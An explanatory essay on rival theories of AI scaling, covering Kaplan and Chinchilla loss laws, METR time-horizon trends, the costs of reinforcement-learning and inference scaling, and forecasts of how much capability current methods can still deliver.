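# Rival theories of AI scaling and their forecasts of remaining capability

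## What scaling theories claim and what "remaining capability" means

Scaling an AI system means improving it by using a larger model, more training data or more computation while keeping the basic method much the same. Since about 2020, researchers have measured how the performance of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changes as these inputs grow. They summarise the measurements in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give a model's error or performance as a function of compute, parameters or data. A scaling law is closer to a trend line than to a law of physics. Researchers choose a family of curves, train a set of models small enough to afford, find the curve that best fits the results, and extend it to larger scales.

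Forecasters use such curves to estimate headroom, the capability that current methods can still deliver. Their estimates differ widely even when they accept the same measurements, partly because they interpret the evidence differently and partly because "how much is left" has at least three meanings. The same forecaster can be optimistic under one meaning and pessimistic under another.

### What goes in and what comes out

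A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and N is the number of parameters. Training text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. After each batch of tokens, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token slightly better. Training compute (C) is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, commonly approximated as C ≈ 6ND. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make the prediction and four more to work out the correction. A fixed amount of compute can therefore train a large model on few tokens or a smaller model on many.

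Two further inputs became important later. RL scaling means spending more compute on reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the outcomes of its own attempts. For example, the model writes out a solution to a maths problem, the solution is marked, and training adjusts the model accordingly. Inference scaling means spending more compute each time someone uses the model, for example by letting it reason longer before it answers. The two are hard to separate in practice. Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the gains from reinforcement learning come from making models able to use longer reasoning well. If so, part of the cost moves from training, which a company pays for once, to every answer the model gives.

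Better algorithms also matter, but C does not include them. Effective compute accounts for them by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives an example using figures from the research institute Epoch AI as of early 2025. Compute was growing about 4-fold a year and algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result about 3-fold a year, so effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year. Ord adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed at every level of quality but don't change how steeply that requirement rises as quality increases.

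Among measures of output, prediction loss is the closest to what training optimizes. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 1.9 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of roughly one in seven.

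The other measures look at what a model can do:

- A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions that the model gets right, so it cannot pass 100%.
- A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against human time.
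- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score per model. A statistical procedure takes results from many benchmarks and estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark together.

The scaling laws with the longest record concern loss, and how a fall in loss turns into success on tasks is a separate question.

### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the standard law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in each input, provided the other inputs were not the bottleneck. For compute, spent in the best way they could find, the fit was

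L ∝ C^-0.05

and the trend showed no sign of bending at the top of their range. They also asked how to divide a growing budget, and their answer was to put most of it into size: N should grow as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. For a thousandfold budget that means a model about 155 times larger reading only 6 or 7 times as much text. Developers went along with this. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) all trained on about 300 billion tokens.

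Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and got a different answer by three different methods. Size and data should grow about equally, each roughly as the square root of compute, or 32-fold each for that thousandfold budget. Their third method fitted the formula that has since become the standard law:

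L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss of the finished model. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes according to the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect reader. A/N^a is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, October 2026) still called this form arguably the most popular one.

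DeepMind then tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as many tokens, using the same compute. The numbers below come from putting both models into the formula, with the more exact constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered from the source file of the 2022 paper.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
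|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size (nats) | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Penalty for limited data (nats) | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Irreducible loss (nats) | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| Predicted loss (nats) | 1.967 | 1.921 |

Gopher's penalty for too little data was four times its penalty for too few parameters. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the parameter penalty a little, but its extra data lowers the data penalty by more. The difference in loss is only 0.05 nats, yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023 to reach 63.4%. The result agrees with the new law's prediction and counts against the old allocation, though Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that it is only one comparison at large scale. They also warn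 that Chinchilla may have seen more of the test material because it was trained on four times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the error in Kaplan's law on the way the earlier runs lowered the learning rate. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, instead traced it to parameter counting. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors and make up a large share of a small model but almost none of a big one. When Pearce and Song applied the Chinchilla law using Kaplan's parameter count and model sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reran the experiments and reproduced Kaplan's law. They also put parameter counting first among the causes, followed by a warm-up period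 too long for small models and by imperfect tuning.

The first theory of scaling fit its own data very well, but its advice was expensive to follow outside that range. The apparent straight line was a short piece of a curve. The evidence against the theory came from a model trained at a scale well beyond the earlier runs to test a rival prediction.

The Chinchilla result gives a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers now often choose to train small models on far more tokens than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. A company that expects heavy use will accept a higher loss for the same training budget to reduce its running costs, which is one reason training compute alone is a poor guide to what a developer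 is trying to achieve.

### One exponent, two readings

With L ∝ C^-0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

This relation can be read as evidence of dependable progress or of poor returns. Kaplan and colleagues report that it held across eight orders of magnitude in compute, so a laboratory can estimate what a larger run will bring before paying for it. Few research investments are that predictable. Ord, in the Forethought essay, calls this "poor but predictable scaling" and points out that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the one before. In most other fields, he says, one would hope to notice an improvement after spending 70 times as much. People who hold these two views accept the same exponent but disagree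 about whether the gain is worth the expense, which the exponent does not settle.

Both readings tend to leave out that Kaplan's formula has no E, the floor on the loss. The 2020 paper concedes that the trend must eventually flatten, since language has non-zero entropy, but its fitted line heads towards zero. Once E is included, the power law applies only to the loss above the floor, which falls a good deal faster. Pearce and Song give C^-0.155 with the original Chinchilla constants and C^-0.178 with corrected ones. Ten times the compute then removes 30% to 34% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute.

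In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that every halving of the error that remains takes a million times as much compute. That is right for total loss in the range Kaplan measured. If "the error that remains" means only the part that scale can still remove, a million is too high by a factor of more than ten thousand. But the floor, the loss that scale cannot remove, also supports Ord's side. At Chinchilla's scale, another tenfold increase in compute would lower total loss by only about 3%, well short of the 11% his figure implies, and total loss could never halve, because half of 1.92 is far below the floor. Ord also notes that Chinchilla's curve bends on a log-log chart, and he takes this to mean that scaling is even worse than a power law. A constant floor produces such a bend, so whether it is bad news depends on whether one cares about total loss or the removable part.

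Kaplan and colleagues offered a thought experiment that bears on the choice. If a string of random tokens were added to the end of every text in the test, every model's loss would rise by the same amount, because no model can predict random tokens. Every percentage improvement would then look smaller, although no model had become worse. The distance from the floor therefore seems the more meaningful number, and a small reduction in it might be a large step in quality. The argument is good, but it depends on knowing where the floor is.

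### Three meanings of headroom

Headroom most literally means the distance to a hard ceiling, which in the standard law is the loss minus E. For Chinchilla, this is 0.23 nats with the 2022 constants. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same formula to data they reconstructed from the paper's chart and got an E of 1.82, which leaves 0.16 nats. The refit therefore cuts the estimated headroom by almost a third for the same model. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that its optimiser had stopped too early. Such ambiguity is common. Mlodozeniec and Frei show two fits to a synthetic data set, each within 1% of the best possible, that differ 74.6-fold in the compute they imply for a given loss. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that a flat stretch of curve may be saturation or may come before a sharp drop.

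The first guess at a ceiling is as old as the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their recommended runs used so little data that, at some point, the predicted loss fell below the limit their data trend set for that amount of data. The two trends crossed at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days (9 × 10^23 FLOP) and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, give or take a factor of ten in compute. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that language models might have extracted all the reliable information in text by this point. The estimate has not held up well, since GPT-4 used more than 20 times that much compute, by the figures in the Forethought essay. The crossing also depended on the slow growth of data in Kaplan's allocation. If data grows as the square root of compute, as Chinchilla recommends, the two trends are almost parallel (exponents of about 0.048 and 0.050) and cross only at a far larger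 scale.

Even a well-measured E would limit only how well a model can predict a certain kind of text. It would not limit how well a system might do mathematics after reinforcement learning, where the training signal is a correct answer. A benchmark's ceiling of 100% likewise limits only the score on that test. The time horizon and the ECI have no maximum in their definitions, though the tasks used to measure them can run out.

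People who design training runs mostly take remaining capability to mean the gain from the next tenfold increase in input. This is the slope of the scaling curve at the field's current position, and it can be estimated without assuming where the curve ends. The two Chinchilla fits differ by almost a third on the distance to the floor, but they put the gain from the next tenfold increase at about 0.07 and 0.05 nats. Either estimate would be adequate for planning a single training run. For inference scaling, the slope may be the only number available. OpenAI's charts for o1, an early reasoning model, show its accuracy on a mathematics contest rising in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the line gives no other indication of where the rise will stop.

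Policy-makers and investors usually want a third quantity, the gain achievable by a given date. This is the slope multiplied by the number of tenfold increases that money, chips, electricity and better algorithms will allow before then. Even a small exponent can produce fast progress if compute grows quickly enough. At the early-2025 pace of 4-fold a year, a tenfold increase in physical compute takes 20 months, and at 12-fold a year, a tenfold increase in effective compute takes 11 months. Halving Kaplan's total loss would then take ten years of growth in physical compute, or between five and six years in effective compute. Halving the removable part would take about three years, or less than two. All these figures assume that the pace holds, which is disputed, and a budget cannot quadruple every year indefinitely.

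Separating these meanings resolves some disagreements and clarifies others. Ord, for example, can agree with Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, two early champions of scaling, that the slope is shallow. He writes that the scaling laws impressed them because there was "a lot of headroom in compute": a big company could still afford training runs thousands of times larger than any before, and the prize seemed worth the cost. So one can hold that returns are poor per unit of resource and that the gains still within reach are very large. Conversely, a forecaster may see no ceiling nearby but expect little improvement by 2030, because she thinks investors will stop paying in 2027. Two people who agree closely about the next model may also disagree widely about the one after it, if one of them puts the floor just below the next model.

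Most of the argument about remaining capability is among four views, each with a different assumption. The steady-growth view assumes that the forces behind past progress will keep compounding at about their past rate, so a measured doubling time can be extrapolated. The rising-cost view assumes that the price of each further gain will outgrow what anyone can or will pay. The levelling-off view assumes that current methods have an inherent limit that more of the same inputs cannot raise. The acceleration view assumes that AI systems will increasingly speed up the research that produces their successors.

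## The view that capability will keep growing at a steady rate

Forecasters who expect steady growth combine two regularities. Each multiplication of effective compute has added roughly the same amount of capability, and effective compute has multiplied by roughly the same factor every year. If a capability score rises by k points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and effective compute grows g-fold a year, then the score rises by

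k × log10(g)

points a year, which is a straight line. The argument already allows for poor returns, provided that the resources keep growing at the same pace.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. Epoch's later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, as in Ord's example, k would be 13 or 14 points. If physical compute then stopped growing and algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, the same k would yield only six or seven points a year. The forecast therefore depends on the supply of compute to 2030 as well as on the returns to it. The rate has also been steady only since 2024. Before April of that year, according to Epoch, the index rose little more than half as fast.

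### How METR fits the trend

Most extrapolations use the time horizon instead. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at them. The team ran 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025 about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure.

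For each model they fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the model would succeed on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and on 20% of tasks four times as long. The measured 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons, so β was typically 1 or a little less.

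Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of h against each model's release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, almost 12 doublings later. The line gave one doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. They trust this slope more than any single horizon because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon together and barely changes the slope.

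METR also tried a straight line through the horizons themselves and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but both fitted badly. The exponential explained at least 96% of the variation with only two parameters. METR rejected a double exponential, whose growth rate can change, because with 12 models the extra parameters would probably fit noise. It also rejected an S-shaped curve, because the early part looks almost the same as an exponential, and without signs of slowing METR saw no way to tell when a plateau would come. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, calls the S-curve "a poor fit" on these grounds. That seems too strong, because an S-curve whose bend lies far ahead would fit about equally well. METR has good reason to prefer the simpler curve for now, but this is not evidence against a later bend.

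### The same trend at different speeds

METR (2026) released revised measurements in January 2026 as Time Horizon 1.1. The new suite has 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time now depended heavily on the year the fit started.

A forecast of when models will reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, shows how much this matters. Kwa and colleagues chose that threshold partly because new employees often start to produce value for their employer after about a month, so a system with that horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as a person does. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Reaching 167 hours from there would require a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings.

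| Source and period | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval | Growth per year | One working month reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019–2025 | 207 | 166–240 | 3.4-fold | spring 2028 |
| METR, since 2019 | 196 | not given | 3.6-fold | early 2028 |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 | 107–161 | 7-fold | mid-2027 |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 | not given | 17-fold | early 2027 |

Two people can therefore agree that growth is exponential, start from the same measurement and still make forecasts that differ by more than a year. An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was six hours, the forecast slips by one doubling, or three months at the fast rate and six and a half at the slow one. METR got a much lower figure, 7 hours 11 minutes, when it left out publicly available tasks. Using that figure would delay the forecast date for a working-month horizon by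 about two months at the fast rate and nearly five at the slow one.

Neither window is obviously right. The long one includes more models and makes cherry-picking harder, but much of it covers systems that nobody builds any more. The short one covers current methods but includes few models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it rested on seven frontier models. Anyone who uses the 89-day rate also accepts that the rate changed in about 2024, and needs a reason to think it won't change again.

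Measurement error seems to be less of a problem for extrapolation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed a doubling time by as much as 10%. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the slope itself.

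Changing the tasks alters the estimated growth rate more. When METR moved to the new suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the estimates for GPT-4 dropped and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical error that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, so the January doubling times are probably a little too short.

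### Through a change of method

The strongest point in favour of the trend may be that it continued while the methods behind it changed. GPT-2 and GPT-3 improved through pre-training, the prediction of text at ever larger scale. By the time of o1 and o3, developers were also scaling reinforcement learning and inference. A forecaster in 2022 who based her estimate on pre-training alone would have had to start again, whereas one who extended the trend would have been roughly right, or too cautious.

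Results for older models support this view. Kwa and colleagues first measured only models from 2023 onwards, on the longer tasks. When they later added very short tasks so that they could include GPT-2 and GPT-3, those models fell roughly on the recent trend line extended backwards. Success rates on tasks of under an hour also rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, both for the cleaner tasks and for the "messier" ones, which have features such as unclear feedback or limited resources. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differ greatly between fields.

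But in an April 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Reinforcement learning may have moved the field to a faster steady rate, or it may have given a one-time boost that will run out. Kwa and colleagues considered both possibilities in 2025 and leaned towards faster growth.

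If the trend holds because researchers keep finding new methods as the gains from old ones slow, then extending it is a forecast about research, and it reveals little about how much more any one method can add. Someone could expect the trend to continue until 2030 and also expect reinforcement learning, as developers now practise it, to be nearly exhausted by 2028.

### Fewer failures per subtask

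One account of why horizons grow exponentially starts from the fact that long tasks contain many steps. Suppose a task consists of n subtasks, the model fails each with probability p, and any failure sinks the whole task. The chance of success is then

(1 − p)^n

and the model succeeds half the time when n is about 0.69/p. At a failure rate of 1% that is 69 subtasks, and at 0.5% it is 138. Halving the failure rate doubles the length of task the model can complete. If p shrinks by a constant percentage each month, the horizon grows exponentially. On this account, going from 12 hours to a working month means making 14 times fewer errors per subtask, for example 0.07% instead of 1%.

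Ord proposed a model of this kind in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), with a constant risk of failure for each additional minute a task would take a human. It implies that horizons at every success rate should grow at the same rate, and in the 2025 data they nearly did, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. The model also implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% one, but METR measured between a quarter and a sixth. METR's choice of curve may explain some of that gap, since METR found that reasonable alternatives could as much as double recent models' 80% horizons. The failures that Kwa and colleagues read through are also consistent with the model. A 2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failed runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1.

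The value p is probably mostly the share of subtasks the model has not learned to do, rather than a rate of random slips. A longer task is more likely to include one of those subtasks. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were random slips, nearly all of these tasks would have shown mixed results.

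This connects the horizon to the scaling laws. If p falls as a power of the resources spent on training, much as the removable part of the loss does, and those resources grow exponentially, then p falls exponentially over time. Forecasters can therefore track the growth in resources instead of extrapolating from dates. If resources doubled half as many times per year, the horizon would take twice as long to double. Nobody has yet established such a power law for METR's tasks. The account also allows for a plateau. If current methods could never teach a model one subtask in a thousand, p would stop falling at 0.1% and the horizon would stop growing at about 690 subtasks, however much compute was used.

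### No warning of the end

A curve fitted to dates has no term for whatever might stop the growth. Critics object that the chart would look the same the year before a stall as in the middle of a long run, so the fit cannot distinguish the two. The subtask account only partly answers this objection, because it leaves open why p keeps falling.

People who extrapolate answer critics by pointing to the track record. Kaplan and colleagues' early guess at a ceiling did not hold up, and simple trend lines have continued past many later claims that progress had stalled. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts made for 2025 and judged them mostly right about benchmarks and mixed on real-world effects. When the METR trend has been wrong, it has underestimated progress. Extrapolating from o3's 110-minute horizon in April 2025 with the 207-day doubling time gives a horizon of about five hours by February 2026,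 but METR measured 12 hours.

The trend's record of successful predictions is fair evidence about the next doubling or two, but weaker evidence about the next ten. A rule that always predicts more of the same is right until the trend ends, so it would have the same run of successes whether the trend was about to end or would continue. There is also some selection in the record, since METR's chart became famous after the line had already been straight for six years.

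Some evidence from late 2026 suggests that growth is speeding up, and some that it is slower than a steady trend implies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are now improving faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the pace on well-defined tasks at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that estimate is right and holds generally, even the 89-day line could be too slow. However, the assessment covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, which covers all developers up to September, shows no such jump. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that task lengths in real work inside OpenAI grew far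 more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

In METR's own November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results on new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities and weaker results where judgment counts. METR's staff, for instance, found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The update's longer tasks also matter for the worked example, in which the fastest of the four rates predicts a horizon of 167 hours in early 2027. The January suite could not confirm such a horizon, because it has no task over 30 hours and METR considers its readings above 16 hours unreliable.

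## The view that further gains will become too expensive

People who hold the rising-cost view accept that current methods can produce more capability, but they expect each further gain to multiply the cost until developers or their customers stop paying, perhaps long before any hard limit on capability matters. METR's trend doesn't show whether anyone could afford to use the models as its tests do, because METR tries to measure the best a model can do at any price and lets AI agents keep working until extra computation stops helping. Ord has made the most detailed case for the rising-cost view in a series of essays from late 2025.

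### Two slopes in the o1 charts

OpenAI's two o1 charts plot accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, against the logarithm of compute. Increasing inference compute about 100-fold raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while increasing RL compute by about the same factor raised it from about 33% to 66%.

Ten times the compute is therefore worth about 30 percentage points for inference and about 16 for RL. With half the slope, RL needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain. If a gain takes k times the inference compute, it takes about k² times the RL compute. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute. (The rounded readings give about 4,300, which is close enough for an argument about orders of magnitude.)

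Ord found the same slope in a later OpenAI graph, where accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold across the training of o1 and o3. Token counts fit the same pattern. o3 had about ten times as much RL training as o1, and o1 needs roughly three times as many tokens (about the square root of ten) to match it. GPT-5 has a similar lead over o3 on tests of programming and science, but there Ord infers the tenfold increase in RL from the pattern he expects. Newer models also differ in other ways, and if better data or a better base model produced part of the lead, the extra RL compute did even less than he supposes.

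### From a slope to a factor of a million

Ord next estimates how much RL would match one step in the GPT series, which he here puts at roughly 100 times the pre-training compute. Two earlier studies, by Andy Jones in 2021 and by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson in 2023, suggest that a developer who wanted the same improvement from inference alone would need about 1,000 times the compute. Squaring 1,000 for RL gives 1,000,000. (This is a different million from the one in Kaplan's law, which is the increase in compute that halves total loss.)

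Ord calls this an educated guess. The middle step looks weakest because Jones worked with board games, and squaring the inference figure magnifies any error in it. A figure of 300 would give an answer of 90,000, while 3,000 would give nine million.

A separate reason to expect low returns from reinforcement learning (RL) is that the model may generate thousands of tokens for a single score, whereas in pre-training it can learn from every token. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

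### Why the first RL gains were almost free

Given such returns, it may seem odd that RL produced a boom. Ord's explanation is that developers started from almost nothing. Suppose RL uses r times as much compute as pre-training. Total training compute is then 1 + r, counted in pre-training runs, and ten times as much RL multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL compute as a share of pre-training | Total before | Total after tenfold RL | Increase in total |
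|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.1-fold |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

By Ord's rule, each row gives the same improvement, about as much as letting the model reason three times longer. At the 1% stage, this takes about a tenth more training compute. That is a very good deal for a company with many users, because tripling the reasoning would triple the cost of every answer. Once RL compute equals pre-training compute, the same improvement takes 5.5 times the total training compute, and after that nearly ten times.

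An xAI chart from July 2025 suggests that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning (RL) as for pre-training. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. By his estimate, developers had by then scaled RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Scaling RL by another millionfold would raise the total cost about a millionfold. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in its data centre with five data centres of that size, and using five years of the world's electricity.

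Ord does not claim that RL stops working at that point. The October essay allowed for one more jump in reasoning from a further tenfold increase. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a version from November 2025, allowed for "another jump or two" from a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase.

### Better algorithms change the slope

Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), called the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin because Ord had read slopes off a few points, on graphs from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures. The complaint about the missing figures is only partly fair, since Ord's November version reproduces a copy of the o1 graphs with relative compute marked, and it confirms the factor of 100. But the points are still few, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the details behind them.

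Epoch's other objection is more serious, because it would hold even if Ord had read the graphs perfectly. The slope depends on how the RL is done. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a tiny part of the budget, so its early slope may have been worse than necessary.

Epoch's evidence comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems and tracked the share R that the model solved as RL compute C increased. An S-shaped curve gave more stable fits than a power law:

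R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the later results, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

The choice of training recipe made a large difference. ScaleRL, the paper's own recipe, had a fitted ceiling of 0.61 ± 0.02, the highest of those compared. In one earlier recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Epoch notes that ScaleRL's slope was also more than twice that of GRPO, a widely used method, though at far lower compute than o1 or o3.

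Doubling the slope would change Ord's conclusion a great deal, because RL would then scale as well as inference. A GPT-sized step would need about 1,000 times the compute instead of 1,000,000. At the early-2025 growth rate of 4-fold a year, that would take five years instead of ten. Both are long waits, but only the ten-year wait looks like the end of RL scaling.

The fitted ceilings, however, suggest that adding RL compute alone will bring limited progress. With B at about 2, the value Khatri and colleagues found for ScaleRL, a run goes from 20% to 80% of its possible gain on only four times the compute, after which more compute adds little. The ceiling of 0.61 applies to one small model trained on one set of problems, so it is not a limit on RL in general. A larger model exceeded the small one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, and longer answers also raised the ceiling. But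 both changes make each use of the model more expensive, and Ord worries most about that cost.

### A bill for every answer

If training costs T, the model gives n answers, and running it costs i per answer, then the average cost of an answer is

T/n + i

As a model is used more, its training cost per answer falls towards zero, but the cost of running it to produce each answer stays the same. Ord estimates that in the first reasoning models, RL added about 1% to the cost of training, while most of the headline gain came from reasoning about 30 times longer. A developer who wants that performance pays about 30 times as much for each answer, however many customers it has. Frontier developers were already spending more on running their models than on training them.

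How much customers will pay for an answer depends on its value and on the price of the alternative, which for much professional work is a person. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* compares the cost of AI with that of a person, using a METR chart of cost against time horizon. It divides the cost of a model's attempt at a task by the hours the task takes a person, then compares the resulting hourly rate with about $120 for a software engineer. The models' lowest rates ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. Rates were far higher near the limit of what each model could do. Grok 4's rose to $13 an hour, GPT-5's rose from $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350 on 90-minute tasks.

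An attempt by o3 therefore costs about $525. Since it fails half the time, a completed task costs over $1,000, compared with $180 for the engineer, and someone still has to check which attempts failed. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord takes this as moderate evidence that frontier agents are becoming less competitive with people as their horizons grow, and that practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

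The evidence is weaker than those dollar figures suggest. The chart covers only a few models, and METR's prices for the OpenAI models appear to have been estimates based on o1. Ord suspects they are several times too high, and correcting them could bring o3's hourly cost below the human rate. The human wage is also only a rough limit, because a company might pay more than $120 an hour for work that it needs by tomorrow or that none of its staff can do, and less for work where an unnoticed failure would be expensive.

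Epoch AI agrees that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs, and that anyone who wants those tasks done must pay for the extra length, but it disputes how long the cost will stay high.

### Cheaper capability, dearer frontier

According to Epoch AI, the price of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring about 27% took o4-mini 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 charges more per token, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Prices fell as chips became cheaper and developers trained models to reason more concisely and small models to imitate the output of large ones. If prices fall tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it will cost $500 two years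 later.

Most later studies also find a fall, but they disagree about its speed, partly because they price different things.

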